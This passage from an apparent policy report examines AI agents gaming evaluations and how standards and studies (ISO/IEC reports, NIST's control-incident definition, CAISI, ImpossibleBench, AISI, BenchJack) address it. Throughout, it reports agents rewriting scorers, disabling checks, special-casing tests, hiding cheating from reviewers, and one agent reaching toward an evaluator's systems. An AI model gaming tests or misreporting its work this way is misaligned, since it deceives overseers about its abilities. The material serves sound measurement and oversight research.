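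The comparison has a serious limit, because people wrote Volkswagen's software and knew what it did. The company could have disclosed it, and prosecutors could ask who had approved it. By accidentally rewarding the wrong thing, a developer can train an agent that disables checks without anyone writing or wanting that behaviour, and perhaps without anyone knowing about it. A prohibition on defeat devices for AI would therefore cover only developers who game a test deliberately.

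### What a separate requirement might contain

A developer can disclose what it optimized even when the system has a habit the developer hasn't noticed. The coaching rule in the *Standards* and the disclosure duty on carmakers suggest requiring this, although neither was written with AI agents in mind. For the calendar agent, the developer might state that it used passing unit tests as the reward on 40,000 repair tasks and chose the released version from twenty candidates by benchmark score. An outside assessor would then at least know about the selection.

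Disclosure may become routine and therefore uninformative. If most developers train coding agents on unit tests, a statement that they do so will appear on most products and do little to distinguish them. To be useful, the disclosure would also have to include how closely the training tests resemble the tests behind the published score. Even then, the company would learn where to look for false passes but not how many there are.

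Validating the test again after retraining would address the second problem. Salaudeen and colleagues describe establishing validity as an iterative process that no single checklist can complete. Applied to retraining, this would mean that the developer checks the test again whenever the metric, or a close variant, has been used as a reward or for selection. If that involves reading 300 passing runs at ten minutes each, it takes 50 hours. A large developer can do this for each release, but probably not for every small update in between, so the requirement would need a threshold for which updates trigger a check. It would also miss an agent that discovers a loophole during the test, because no retraining would have triggered the check.

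Atinafu and Cohen propose measuring evaluation integrity separately, so that each result comes with a record of whether the agent interfered with the evaluation. Their software checks whether the scoring code has changed, logs which files the training process opens, and compares the reported score with one from a trusted copy of the scorer. A mismatch in scores without other evidence of tampering counts as inconclusive.

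Besides the scripted attacks, the researchers ran agents told only to improve the metric. Those agents tried to change the scoring code in about half of the runs and never tried to read the test data during training. Half of the runs ended in a compromised score when the scorer was unprotected, and none did when it was locked. The experiment covered two small open models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen. The runs were divided equally between two agent designs, so an average of one half could hide a large difference between the designs. The experiment is weak evidence of how often today's leading agents would try to change their scoring code.

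The detectors raised no false alarms in 960 control runs. But the control agent didn't change any code, so these runs don't show whether the detectors would falsely flag an agent that edits a lot of code for good reasons.

The calendar agent also exposes a gap in this measure of integrity. It doesn't tamper with the scorer or read hidden answers, and a trusted copy of the same unit tests would also record a pass, so the detectors would find no compromise. To catch the disabled check, the integrity record would have to include how the agent passed the tests, so somebody would have to decide in advance which methods count as repairs.

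### Filing the failure under control

Another way to give the failure its own category is to treat it as a loss of control over the agent. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines a "control incident". In one, an agent "takes significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the controls, security measures or policies (explicit or implicit) that its operator uses to set the scope of the task or ensure human oversight.

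This definition drops the assumption that the AI system is passive. The agencies note that in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. A few months earlier at NIST, Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had presented a working definition in which AI was the victim or target.

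The argument for treating gaming this way, again a reconstruction, is that a false score may be the least important result of an agent's behaviour. A company that corrects only the score still has an agent that removes safeguards when they get in its way. In July 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation, and METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked. In a case like that, a report on measurement validity alone would omit most of what the affected company needs to know.

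The definition also does not require a choice between blaming the agent and blaming the test. The agencies' examples of what a control incident could involve include an agent "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error", so an event can be a control incident even when careless test design contributed to it.

Whether a gamed evaluation fits depends largely on the words "significant" and "uninstructed". An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. National Law Review summarizes the question as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. Behaviour that an agent learned from a badly designed reward should count as uninstructed, since nobody directed it. But the agencies treat actions that result from an intentional backdoor, or from malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads, as instructed. TechRadar's *NIST published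 the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls this exclusion a blind spot. It is one for measurement, because a pass is just as false if the agent disabled the check on a stranger's instructions as if it did so unprompted.

The table applies the definition to several ways of getting a misleading score.

| What happened | Control incident? | Reason |
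|---|---|---|
| The agent rewrites the scorer to report full marks | Probably | It compromises a control that the operator imposed |
| The agent disables the check in the calendar program | Doubtful | An implicit policy may forbid this, but a single edit in an isolated test may not be significant |
| The agent looks up a published fix | Only if the operator's rules exclude it | Using the internet may be within the scope of the task |
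| Hidden text from an attacker tells the agent to disable the check | No | The agencies count this as an instruction |
| The agent works carefully only when it recognizes a test | Probably not | Each action may be within the scope of the task |
| A developer releases the luckiest of twenty versions | No | No agent took an uninstructed action |
| A developer tunes a system to a reused test set | No | The developer made the choices |

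The definition fits best when an agent interferes with the test itself. It fits poorly when training or selection makes the score misleading, because there is then no uninstructed action to report. An agent may also cause a control incident without making its score less accurate, for example by emailing an outsider without permission during a test but earning all its points legitimately. A company therefore cannot tell from its incident log alone whether a score is accurate.

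NIST may eventually cover some of the remaining cases in its incident-response guidance. According to MeriTalk, it is considering a two-part update, with Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. An agent that repeatedly disables checks could count as malfunctioning under Part B, even if no single edit is significant enough for a control incident. A version chosen from twenty because it scored highest by luck still could not count, because it has not malfunctioned. NIST has set no deadline for either part.

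## Whether ISO/IEC quality and testing standards name the failure

ISO and the IEC also publish documents on the quality and testing of AI systems that are much more detailed than the definitions NIST borrowed. If these documents cover gaming, its absence from the definitions matters less. Two of them, a 2020 testing guide and a 2024 safety report, name reward hacking, but both are technical reports, which give information and set no requirements. Reward hacking does not appear in the headings of the documents that set requirements, although an assessor could apply some of their clauses to a gamed score.

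In an International Standard or a technical specification, ISO and the IEC use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. They sell the full texts, and several of the free previews contain little more than headings and definitions.

### The quality model in ISO/IEC 25059

ISO/IEC 25059 divides the quality of an AI system into characteristics and sub-characteristics, which a buyer can use as a checklist when writing requirements. ISO and the IEC published it in June 2023, and ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2024) is the European adoption of the same text. It extends a family of software standards known as SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation). A draft second edition, in CEN's *Software engineering*, defines three sub-characteristics that bear on the calendar agent. (CEN is a European standards body.)

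Functional correctness is the degree to which a system "provides the correct results with the needed degree of precision". If an agent repairs 50 of 100 faults but the unit tests report 70 passes, only the 50 repairs are correct under this definition, and the 20 false passes are excluded. According to a note, AI systems do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances. This is true, but it concerns the system's errors, not the grader's, so a buyer who sees 70 passes will probably worry about the 30 failures rather than the 20 false passes.

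Functional adaptability is the degree to which a system can accurately acquire information from data, or from the results of its previous actions, and use it in future predictions. An agent that learns from its rewards that disabling a check makes tests pass is adaptable in this sense. In the draft, CEN warns that more adaptability is not always better, because it can make "unhelpful outcomes" more likely as the system builds on its previous choices. This fairly describes how reward hacking develops, but a company that sees only a rising pass rate will not consider the outcome unhelpful.

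Robustness is how well a system can maintain its functional correctness "under any circumstances", wording that ISO/IEC TS 5723 softened. An agent that repairs 70 faults under test but 45 at the company fails this requirement, while one that repairs 50 in both places meets it fully, even if it disables checks in both.

These three sub-characteristics belong to product quality, which concerns the system's own properties. The standard has a separate model for quality in use, which concerns what happens when people use the system for some purpose. Its characteristics in the 2023 edition include effectiveness, satisfaction and freedom from risk. If customers book appointments on the wrong weekday, the agent has done badly on effectiveness and economic risk. Satisfaction may stay high for a while, since the manager still sees passing tests. Quality in use is better for detecting gaming because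 much of the evidence comes from outside the test, but that evidence appears after the damage has happened.

National standards bodies voted on the second edition between December 18, 2025 and March 12, 2026, and CEN lists July 2027 as the publication date of the European version. The main changes are alignment with newer SQuaRE standards, a model for the quality of AI services, and environmental sustainability, none of which concerns metric gaming.

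### Evaluation guidance in ISO/IEC TS 25058

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 25058, *Systems and software engineering* (2024), gives guidance on evaluating a system against this model. It sets no thresholds, because these vary from system to system. For functional correctness, it recommends measurements that suit the problem and the stakeholders' objectives, representative data, a final test on new data, and monitoring in production. Even if the company followed these recommendations, the calendar agent would keep its 70 passes if the same unit tests were used each time.

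Two of the recommended testing methods could do better. One is having a panel of experts review the test results, which ISO/IEC suggests for systems that replace expert judgment. The other, metamorphic testing, checks a relationship between outputs instead of a single right answer. In a calendar, for example, moving a date forward by one day should always move the weekday forward by one. The calendar with the disabled check breaks this rule on February 29.

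But the system under evaluation is the agent, not the calendar. A tester who applies the method to the agent might reword the bug report and see whether the agent still passes. An agent that disables the check both times will pass. The method exposes the false pass only if the tester applies it to the repaired program, and she then needs a suitable rule for every program.

The guidance on functional adaptability is more worrying. ISO/IEC recommends that an AI system adapt to changes in production data through continuous learning, reinforcement learning or automated retraining. It also recommends that the organization build a feedback loop that monitors the system, analyzes whether it needs to adapt, plans a change and carries it out. If the company's loop monitors the pass rate and retrains the agent on attempts that passed, it automates the training described in the earlier example, in which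 passes rose while repairs collapsed.

The company would also judge this a success, because ISO/IEC recommends evaluating adaptability with the same kinds of measurements as functional correctness. The clause contains no warning that a system can adapt to the measurement. ISO and the IEC have marked TS 25058 for revision, so they could add one.

### A metric that meets every criterion on past data

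A company advised to choose the right measurement needs a way to tell whether a measurement is right. ISO/IEC 25020, the measurement framework in the SQuaRE family, covers how to select quality measures. An older American standard, IEEE 1061, whose last full edition dates from 1998, gives six criteria for validating a software metric. Each criterion compares the metric with a more direct measurement of the same quality.

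Suppose programmers examine six successive versions of an agent, none of which disables checks. The versions repair 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 of 100 faults and pass the unit tests on 21, 31, 43, 52, 61 and 72. The developer then trains a seventh version for several rounds on attempts that passed the tests. It passes the tests on 90 faults but repairs 7. The company considers an agent good if it repairs at least 45 of the 100 faults.

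| Criterion | What it requires | First six versions | With the seventh version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The metric explains enough of the variation in quality | It explains 99.8 percent | It explains about 1 percent |
| Tracking | When quality changes, the metric changes in the same direction | Passes rise with every rise in repairs | Passes rise by 18 while repairs fall by 63 |
| Consistency | The metric ranks products in order of quality | The order is the same | The worst version ranks first |
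| Predictability | The metric predicts quality within a set error | The pass count is within 8 percent of the repairs | The pass count is 90 and the repairs are 7 |
| Discriminative power | The metric separates good products from bad ones | A cut-off of 45 passes separates them | The worst version lands among the good ones |
| Reliability | The other criteria hold in a set percentage of applications | They held in all 20 past applications | They held in 20 of 21, or 95 percent |

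Reliability has a third meaning here, which is how often the metric satisfies the other criteria. If the company requires 95 percent, the metric still meets this criterion after the seventh version has caused it to fail the others.

The last column also depends on somebody knowing that the seventh version made only 7 repairs. Without a programmer's review, the company has only a score of 90 and a metric with an excellent record. IEEE 1061 requires revalidating a predictive metric before using it in another environment or application. An assessor could reasonably treat training on the metric as a new application, or conclude that nothing relevant has changed because the company, the tests and the kind of fault are all the same.

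Cem Kaner and Walter Bond criticized this approach in *Software Engineering Metrics*, a 2004 conference paper. Correlating a metric with another measurement is little use if that measurement does not capture the quality either, and they thought the standard gave too little attention to what the quality is (the "construct," in test theory) and why the metric should follow it. They proposed ten questions to ask about any metric, including how the attribute relates to the metric's value and what the foreseeable side effects of using it are. For example, if a manager judges software testers by the number of bugs they report, testers may report many trivial bugs and neglect the difficult ones.

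The company needed to ask the question about side effects. If the developer had asked it before training the seventh version, she would have had to think about how an agent could pass without repairing anything. She might not have thought of disabled checks, but unlike the six statistical criteria, the question would have given her a reason to look at the code again after training.

### Reward hacking as a characteristic in the 2020 testing guide

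ISO/IEC's technical report on testing AI-based systems, *Software and systems engineering* (TR 29119-11, 2020), calls the failure reward hacking. It defines the term as what an agent does to maximize its reward function "to the detriment of meeting the original objective". Disabling a check to earn a training reward fits this definition exactly. The definition fits less well when an agent finds the loophole during a test, because the score may not be its reward. It does not cover a developer who releases whichever of twenty versions scored highest by luck.

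Reward hacking also has its own clause, 5.4, although the free preview contains only the heading. Clause 5 covers the characteristics of AI systems, and the neighbouring headings are side-effects and alignment with human values. Clause 6.1 lists the challenges of testing such systems, including self-learning, bias and complexity, but has no heading for reward hacking. A tester who uses clause 6.1 as a checklist could therefore overlook reward hacking.

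ISO/IEC calls the "test oracle problem" the main challenge, meaning that testers struggle to determine the expected result and so whether a test has passed. Gaming creates almost the opposite difficulty, because the calendar's unit tests give a clear but wrong verdict. The report defines a term for such a verdict, "false positive". It would be more useful if it connected this definition to its definition of reward hacking, since reward hacking is one way a system can produce false positives.

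### Reward hacking as a risk factor in the 2024 safety report

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers functional safety, which broadly means protection that depends on a system working correctly. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Clause 8.4.3.1, "Reward hacking algorithms", is in a chapter on properties and risk factors. It describes AI technology that "games" its reward function, reaching a solution that is mathematically better but dangerous if it violates real-world assumptions. In its example, a system earns rewards for detecting people during a camera sweep, so it follows the people it has found and may miss critical events elsewhere.

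The first of the report's two countermeasures is an independent system that verifies the main system's reward claims and keeps learning to counter it. Suppose the developer of the calendar agent adds a verifier that withholds the reward when it finds a disabled check. In the earlier training example, 5 of 100 attempts disabled a check and always passed, while genuine attempts succeeded 40 percent of the time. If the verifier catches a fraction q of the disabled checks and accepts every real repair, each round of training multiplies the odds of a disabled check by (1 − q)/0.4. Disabled checks therefore become rarer only if q is above 0.6. A verifier that catches 80 percent of them halves the odds each round.

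But this assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch every disabled check. Suppose the agent disables checks in two ways. The checker always catches the first, which accounts for four of the five cases, and never catches the second. It still catches 80 percent at first, and after one round the share of attempts with a disabled check falls from 5 to 2.6 percent. But the odds of the second kind grow by a factor of 2.5 each round, and after five rounds it appears in 51 percent of attempts. The developer would have seen the early improvement and might have stopped looking. The report's condition that the checker keep learning is therefore essential, but it is hard to meet, because the checker cannot learn without some sign of what it is missing.

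The other countermeasure is to train a separate reward function beforehand, "based solely on the desired outcome". The developer could train it on programmers' judgments of finished repairs, which would remove the unit tests from the reward. But a learned reward is also a proxy and has the weakness that Gao and colleagues found.

Reward hacking appears again in clause 9, on verification and validation. According to a note there, people who work in machine learning use "validation" to mean checking that training is converging. Convergence does not guarantee the product's quality, and the Bureau of Indian Standards gives reward hacking as the example. The calendar agent's training, for instance, could converge on disabling checks. ISO and the IEC come closer to linking reward hacking with validation here than in their other AI standards.

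Other parts of the report support the argument that evidence expires when a system changes. Its introduction warns that continuous improvement undermines verification and validation as the system's behaviour moves away from what people tested. But a later clause lists the section that covers reward hacking among the causes of long-term drift, and gives retraining and updating as the remedy. Retraining the agent on the same reward will probably make the gaming worse.

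The report also states that metrics "reduce information" and can obscure safety problems, so developers typically use several. Before they use a simulator to validate an AI system, they should know whether the simulator is valid. One attribute to assess is its capability, the extent to which tests reveal faults. If a company applied the same idea to its unit tests, it would find that they expose only 30 of the agent's 50 failed repairs. This is a check on measurement validity, though the report doesn't call it that. However, the clause is about virtual testing tools and mainly addresses how closely they resemble the real world, so a software company would have to work out for itself that the idea applies to unit tests.

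TR 5469 is a technical report, so it cannot require anyone to do any of this. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on the report, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications. That may explain why ISO and the IEC started with an informative report rather than requirements, but it leaves manufacturers without a rule to follow.

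### The ISO/IEC 42119 testing series

The newer 42119 series is a more likely place for a rule, because ISO and the IEC intend it to contain requirements as well as guidance. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, November 2025), is a technical specification that applies the general software testing standards to AI. Testers identify a system's risks and choose tests to match. The headings cover data quality, model testing and measures of test coverage, and none mentions reward hacking. The text under them could still mention it, and the annexes on characteristics of AI systems and on an example risk assessment would be natural places to do so.

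The risk-based approach would handle gaming well once somebody had identified it as a risk. A tester could then plan to read the code behind a sample of passes. But she might miss gaming if she looks for signs of falling performance. ISO/IEC defines concept drift, for example, as a change in input data that leads to "decreased model performance", whereas gaming raises measured performance.

The document defines ground truth as the value attached to an item of labelled data, with a note that the term does not imply that the label always matches the real world. The same caution applies to a unit test that labels a broken calendar as repaired.

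Other parts of the series cover verification and validation analysis (Part 3), red teaming (Part 7) and generative AI systems that answer text prompts (Part 8). Red teaming, which usually means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, could expose gaming if the team also attacked the test.

### What the management standards would add

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, and organizations can be certified against it. ISO/IEC 23894, from the same year, gives guidance on AI risk management and contains no requirements. Annexes to both list broad sources of risk, such as the complexity of the environment, the level of automation and machine learning itself. A company could classify metric gaming under machine learning.

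Once the company lists gaming as a risk source, ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to assess the likelihood and consequences of gaming, choose a treatment, and keep records. The treatment might be to have programmers read 300 passing runs before each release. If they find disabled checks, the company has to correct the problem, look for its cause, and consider whether similar problems exist beyond the test where they found the gaming.

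The standard also requires an organization to choose monitoring and measurement methods that ensure valid results, so an auditor could ask how the company knows that a pass means a repair. But ISO uses the same wording in its management standards on many subjects, and the clause does not explain what makes a result valid when an AI system has learned from the measurement. An auditor who has never heard of disabled checks may be satisfied with a documented test procedure. The requirement's effectiveness against gaming therefore depends heavily on whether the company or the auditor already knows about the problem.

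### NIST's outline for an ISO/IEC standard

NIST has proposed adding measurement validity explicitly to ISO/IEC's AI vocabulary. NIST's *Outline* (2025) describes a "zero draft", a preliminary text for a future standard on TEVV. Its list of terms to define includes the validity and the reliability "of a TEVV approach". Both are properties of the test, which are missing from section 3.1 of the AI RMF. NIST would also keep the ISO 9000 meaning of validation, so the standard could distinguish a valid system from a valid score.

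The outline also explains how a test can miss its construct. NIST points out that if an organization evaluates the security of a model alone, its findings will not reflect the security of the whole system. Simplifying a concept may make an evaluation more reliable (that is, repeatable) but less valid. Unit tests are a good example, since they reduce "the fault is repaired" to a few results that anyone can reproduce.

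NIST treats evaluation results as time-bound because environments change and some systems keep learning, and it suggests continuous or regular re-evaluation. It mentions contamination briefly but not gaming or reward hacking, so even this standard might call for valid tests without noting that the system itself can invalidate a test.

NIST took comments on the outline until September 12, 2025. It planned to write the full text and then submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee for AI. SC 42 would have to accept the project, and NIST would have no more influence over the result than a typical contributor. NIST's August 2026 request for comments on NIST AI 200-2 suggests that it had still not settled the vocabulary.

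### The documents compared

In the table, "by implication" means that an assessor could apply the text to a gamed score, although the wording, definitions or headings described above do not mention gaming.

| Document | Status | Names the failure? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25059 | International Standard, 2023; second edition went to a vote that closed in March 2026 | By implication | Quality requirements that cover correctness, adaptability, robustness and quality in use |
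| ISO/IEC TS 25058 | Technical specification, 2024, marked for revision; recommendations | By implication | Suitable measurements, new test data, expert panels and monitoring |
| ISO/IEC 25020 | International Standard on quality measurement | By implication | Care in selecting quality measures |
| IEEE 1061 | Older American standard, 1998 edition | By implication | Six statistical criteria, and revalidation for a new environment or application |
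| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 | Technical report, 2020; information only | Yes, in definition 3.1.65 and clause 5.4, as a system characteristic | No requirements |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, 2024; information only | Yes, in clause 8.4.3.1 as a risk factor, and in a note to clause 9.1 | No requirements; it describes an independent check on rewards and a separate reward function |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Technical specification, 2025; requirements and guidance | Not in its headings; by implication | Tests chosen according to identified risks |
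| ISO/IEC 42001 | International Standard, 2023; requirements | By implication | Risk assessment and treatment, valid monitoring results and corrective action |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | International Standard, 2023; guidance | By implication | Identification, analysis and treatment of AI risks |
| NIST's zero draft on TEVV | Outline, 2025; comments closed in September 2025 | No, though it covers the validity of tests | Definitions of validity and reliability for tests, and regular re-evaluation where needed |

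## Whether better tests keep up with systems that game them

The ISO/IEC standards mostly leave it to testers to notice gaming, so much depends on whether testers can fix their tests as fast as AI systems find ways around them. The three views of the failure lead to different expectations about whether testers can do this.

If gaming is a defect in the test, repairing the test should lower the rate of gaming, and the rate should stay low when newer models take the repaired test. If gaming comes from optimization, it should return as developers train models harder on similar metrics, or as models become more capable. The view that the definitions already cover gaming is compatible with any rate, but it is useful in practice only if assessors can detect gamed scores with reasonable effort.

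If researchers repair a test and immediately rerun the same model on it, they learn whether the repair works against that model but very little about whether it will work against next year's models.

### CAISI's search of its old logs

Hamin and Edelman ran CAISI's transcript-review tool on transcripts from earlier evaluations. The tool used three language models as reviewers (CAISI, *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Each reviewer had a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, plus a category for anything else. It gave each suspected case a confidence score from 1 to 10 and marked whether the cheating had led directly to a pass.

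CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every reported case of successful cheating. Those checks remove false alarms but can't find cases the reviewers missed, so the percentages below are lower bounds.

| Benchmark | How agents got the pass | Share of logs, at least | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking challenges) | Finding published answers online | 0.3% | GPT-5 three times, o3 once |
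| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Looking up newer versions of the code | 0.1% | o3 twice |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removing checks or adding special rules for the tests | 0.2% | o4-mini five times |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench (15 tasks) | Causing the required effect without the intended vulnerability | 4.8% | Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o |

These percentages are averages over models that behaved differently. The 0.2 percent for SWE-bench Verified comes from five cases in 2,490 runs by five models. All five cases were o4-mini's, so 0.2 percent is not the rate for any single model.

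The Cybench result is roughly what the optimization view predicts. NIST describes o3 and GPT-5 as more recent and more capable than the other models in those logs, and GPT-5 found answers online more often than o3 did. But this pattern comes from four runs. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, CAISI found successful cheating by o3 and o4-mini but none by the newer GPT-5. The CVE-Bench cases, which cluster on a few weak tasks, fit the defect view better.

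Failed attempts to game the tests were much more common than successful ones. In the Cybench logs, all 14 models that CAISI checked for guessing tried at least once to guess the secret string that proves a challenge is solved, and some did so in most of their attempts at the challenges. None guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited the test files at least once, without success.

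Whether guessing should count as cheating is debatable, since a student who guesses in an exam has usually broken no rule. The edited test files are better evidence of cheating. Restoring the files protected the scores, as the defect view predicts, but the models still tried to game the tests.

### Why the old logs can't show a trend

Comparing pooled cheating rates in CAISI's logs by model age could show a rise when cheating had fallen, or the reverse. NIST warns that different benchmarks may have results from different models and different numbers of runs per task, because CAISI collected the logs for other purposes.

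Suppose an old model cheats successfully in 2 percent of runs on benchmark A and 10 percent on benchmark B, and a new model does so in 1 percent and 5 percent. An evaluator has 900 runs of the old model on A and 100 on B, which gives 18 + 10 = 28 successful cheats in 1,000 runs, or 2.8 percent. She has 100 runs of the new model on A and 900 on B, which gives 1 + 45 = 46, or 4.6 percent. The pooled rate rises by nearly two-thirds even though the new model cheats successfully half as often on each benchmark.

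She could avoid this by comparing models on one benchmark at a time, but CAISI's counts per benchmark are small. CAISI (2025) presents its warning about more capable models only as a possibility, and the logs don't show whether it is coming true.

### Tasks that an agent can pass only by gaming

Researchers can avoid searching for rare cases by making honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this with two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a set of smaller programming problems. It changes the unit tests to contradict the written task description. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer, and the "conflicting" version adds a test whose expected answer contradicts that of an existing test. For SWE-bench, the paper discards a changed task if either the official fix or the unmodified code passes it.

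The instructions told the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. An agent that passed had therefore almost certainly gamed the tests. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the 349 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

The one-off result has a fairly innocent explanation in some cases, since an agent might take a single odd test as a correction to the description. That explanation doesn't work for the conflicting tasks. GPT-5 still passed more than half of those tasks, even though no program can satisfy both tests without cheating.

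More capable models generally cheated more often, which supports the optimization view. Among the Claude models, however, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7. Agents also cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand the code even to take a shortcut, which would explain why more capable models tend to cheat more.

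CAISI found no gaming of the tests by GPT-5 in 498 ordinary SWE-bench Verified tasks, while Zhong and colleagues found it in 76 percent of the impossible ones. This is partly because CAISI's grader restored the tests and its reviewers may have missed some cases. But an agent that can repair a fault honestly also has less reason to game the test. If an agent repairs 90 faults in 100 and games half of the remaining ten, it produces 5 false passes. If a better agent repairs 98 and games 80 percent of the remaining two, it produces fewer than 2. The better agent is more inclined to game a test it can't pass honestly, but it would show less gaming on an ordinary benchmark, and its false passes would rise again on a harder one.

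Zhong and colleagues also changed the conditions while keeping the model the same, which makes their study unusually useful for judging repairs.

| Change to the test conditions | Tasks | Model | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
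| Stricter instructions | Conflicting SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| An option to stop and call for a human | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and call for a human | Conflicting SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| No repeated submissions with feedback | Conflicting SWE-bench | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |

Changing only the wording of the instructions cut the model's cheating rate from 92 to 1 percent, so a cheating rate is meaningful only if the instructions are reported with it. The wording did not significantly change scores on the original LiveCodeBench tasks, so an evaluator who looked only at those scores would not have noticed its effect on cheating.

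These results favour repair, but less so on complicated tasks. The same kind of instruction nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on small problems but left its cheating rate above 50 percent on SWE-bench. The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the OpenAI models. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but also lowered honest performance. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and maintained honest performance, but agents could still write code that treated the tested cases specially.

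### Attempts in AISI's cybersecurity tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied newer models in cybersecurity tests that require a model to find a hidden string in a simulated computer environment without leaving the task's stated scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts any action outside that scope or against the rules as cheating, without implying that the model meant to deceive anyone. AISI used a language-model monitor to review each run, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on cases that people had found.

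All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1 percent of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. AISI saw no clear tendency for cheating to rise or fall with capability, and suggests that the details of a model's training, including alignment training, matter more.

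This counts against the idea that capability alone brings gaming back. It counts less against the idea that optimization brings it back, because AISI's explanation is that training shapes the behaviour. The data are also too imprecise to rule out a small trend. With 475 runs, a rate of 14.1 percent has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If AISI ran the other models about as often, chance alone could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models.

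These figures count attempts to cheat. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of their knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. AISI's tests have therefore kept up so far with the help of human readers, but AISI says the extra checking slows its work.

The rate of attempts also doesn't reflect how serious each one is. AISI had accidentally made one task impossible to solve. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. A test designer who counts cases would record this as one attempt, the same as a search for a published answer.

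### How much the detectors miss

Nearly every pass on ImpossibleBench is gamed, so researchers can also use it to test detectors. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to review transcripts of such passes. The reviewers caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench. In one case, a reviewer missed the cheating after accepting the agent's claim that the wrong behaviour was for "backward compatibility", meaning support for older code.

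Asking the tested model about its cheating also works poorly. AISI found that models, when asked, described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

An evaluator who knows that her detector catches half of all gaming can double her count to estimate the true total. But she knows the detector's success rate only for the kinds of gaming she tested it on. If a new model games the test in ways that are harder to recognize, that rate falls without her knowing. Suppose gaming rises from 10 to 20 percent of runs while the detector's success rate falls from 80 to 40 percent. She would measure 8 percent both times and report no trend.

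METR (2026) raises a similar worry in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It found it somewhat reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was easy to see, and wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of bad behaviour is therefore hard to interpret, because repaired tests, better training and worse detection would all produce one.

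A company that relies on the existing definitions can therefore probably use an automated reviewer to find most gamed passes in small programs. Based on these figures, the reviewer would miss at least a third of those in large programs.

### Repairs that stop one exploit

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether repairs hold. The paper's system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its flaws, and write a program that scores as high as possible without doing any of the tasks. In ten benchmarks for software repair, web browsing, desktop use and similar work, BenchJack found 219 flaws, and its exploits got nearly perfect scores on nine of them.

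Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair each benchmark, and almost every original exploit stopped working. But when BenchJack searched the repaired benchmarks for new exploits, only four repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, remained highly exploitable.

A tester who checked each repair only by rerunning the exploit that prompted it would have wrongly concluded that nearly all of the repairs had succeeded. CAISI's log review has the same weakness if evaluators use it only to find loopholes to close, because closing a known loophole doesn't reveal how many others lead to the same score.

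The repairs failed mainly where the benchmark runs the agent's work and the scoring in the same environment, so the agent's files can affect the score. A patch doesn't change that arrangement, so the designers would have to rebuild the benchmark. On the four sounder benchmarks, Wang and colleagues repeated the repair and the search three times. The exploitable share fell below 10 percent on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena.

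This is good support for the defect view, at least for benchmarks with a sound design. But zero means only that one auditing agent found nothing more. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of auditor in every round, so the experiment can't show whether the repairs would hold against a more capable one, which is where they should fail if the optimization view is right. The auditor could also read the benchmark's code in advance, which a model taking the test may not be able to do. The study therefore measures what gaming could achieve, but not how often models do it.

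Most of the worst flaws were in the software around the test, such as scoring programs that rely on files the agent can change. Fixing that software would not stop the calendar agent, which passes without altering the scorer.

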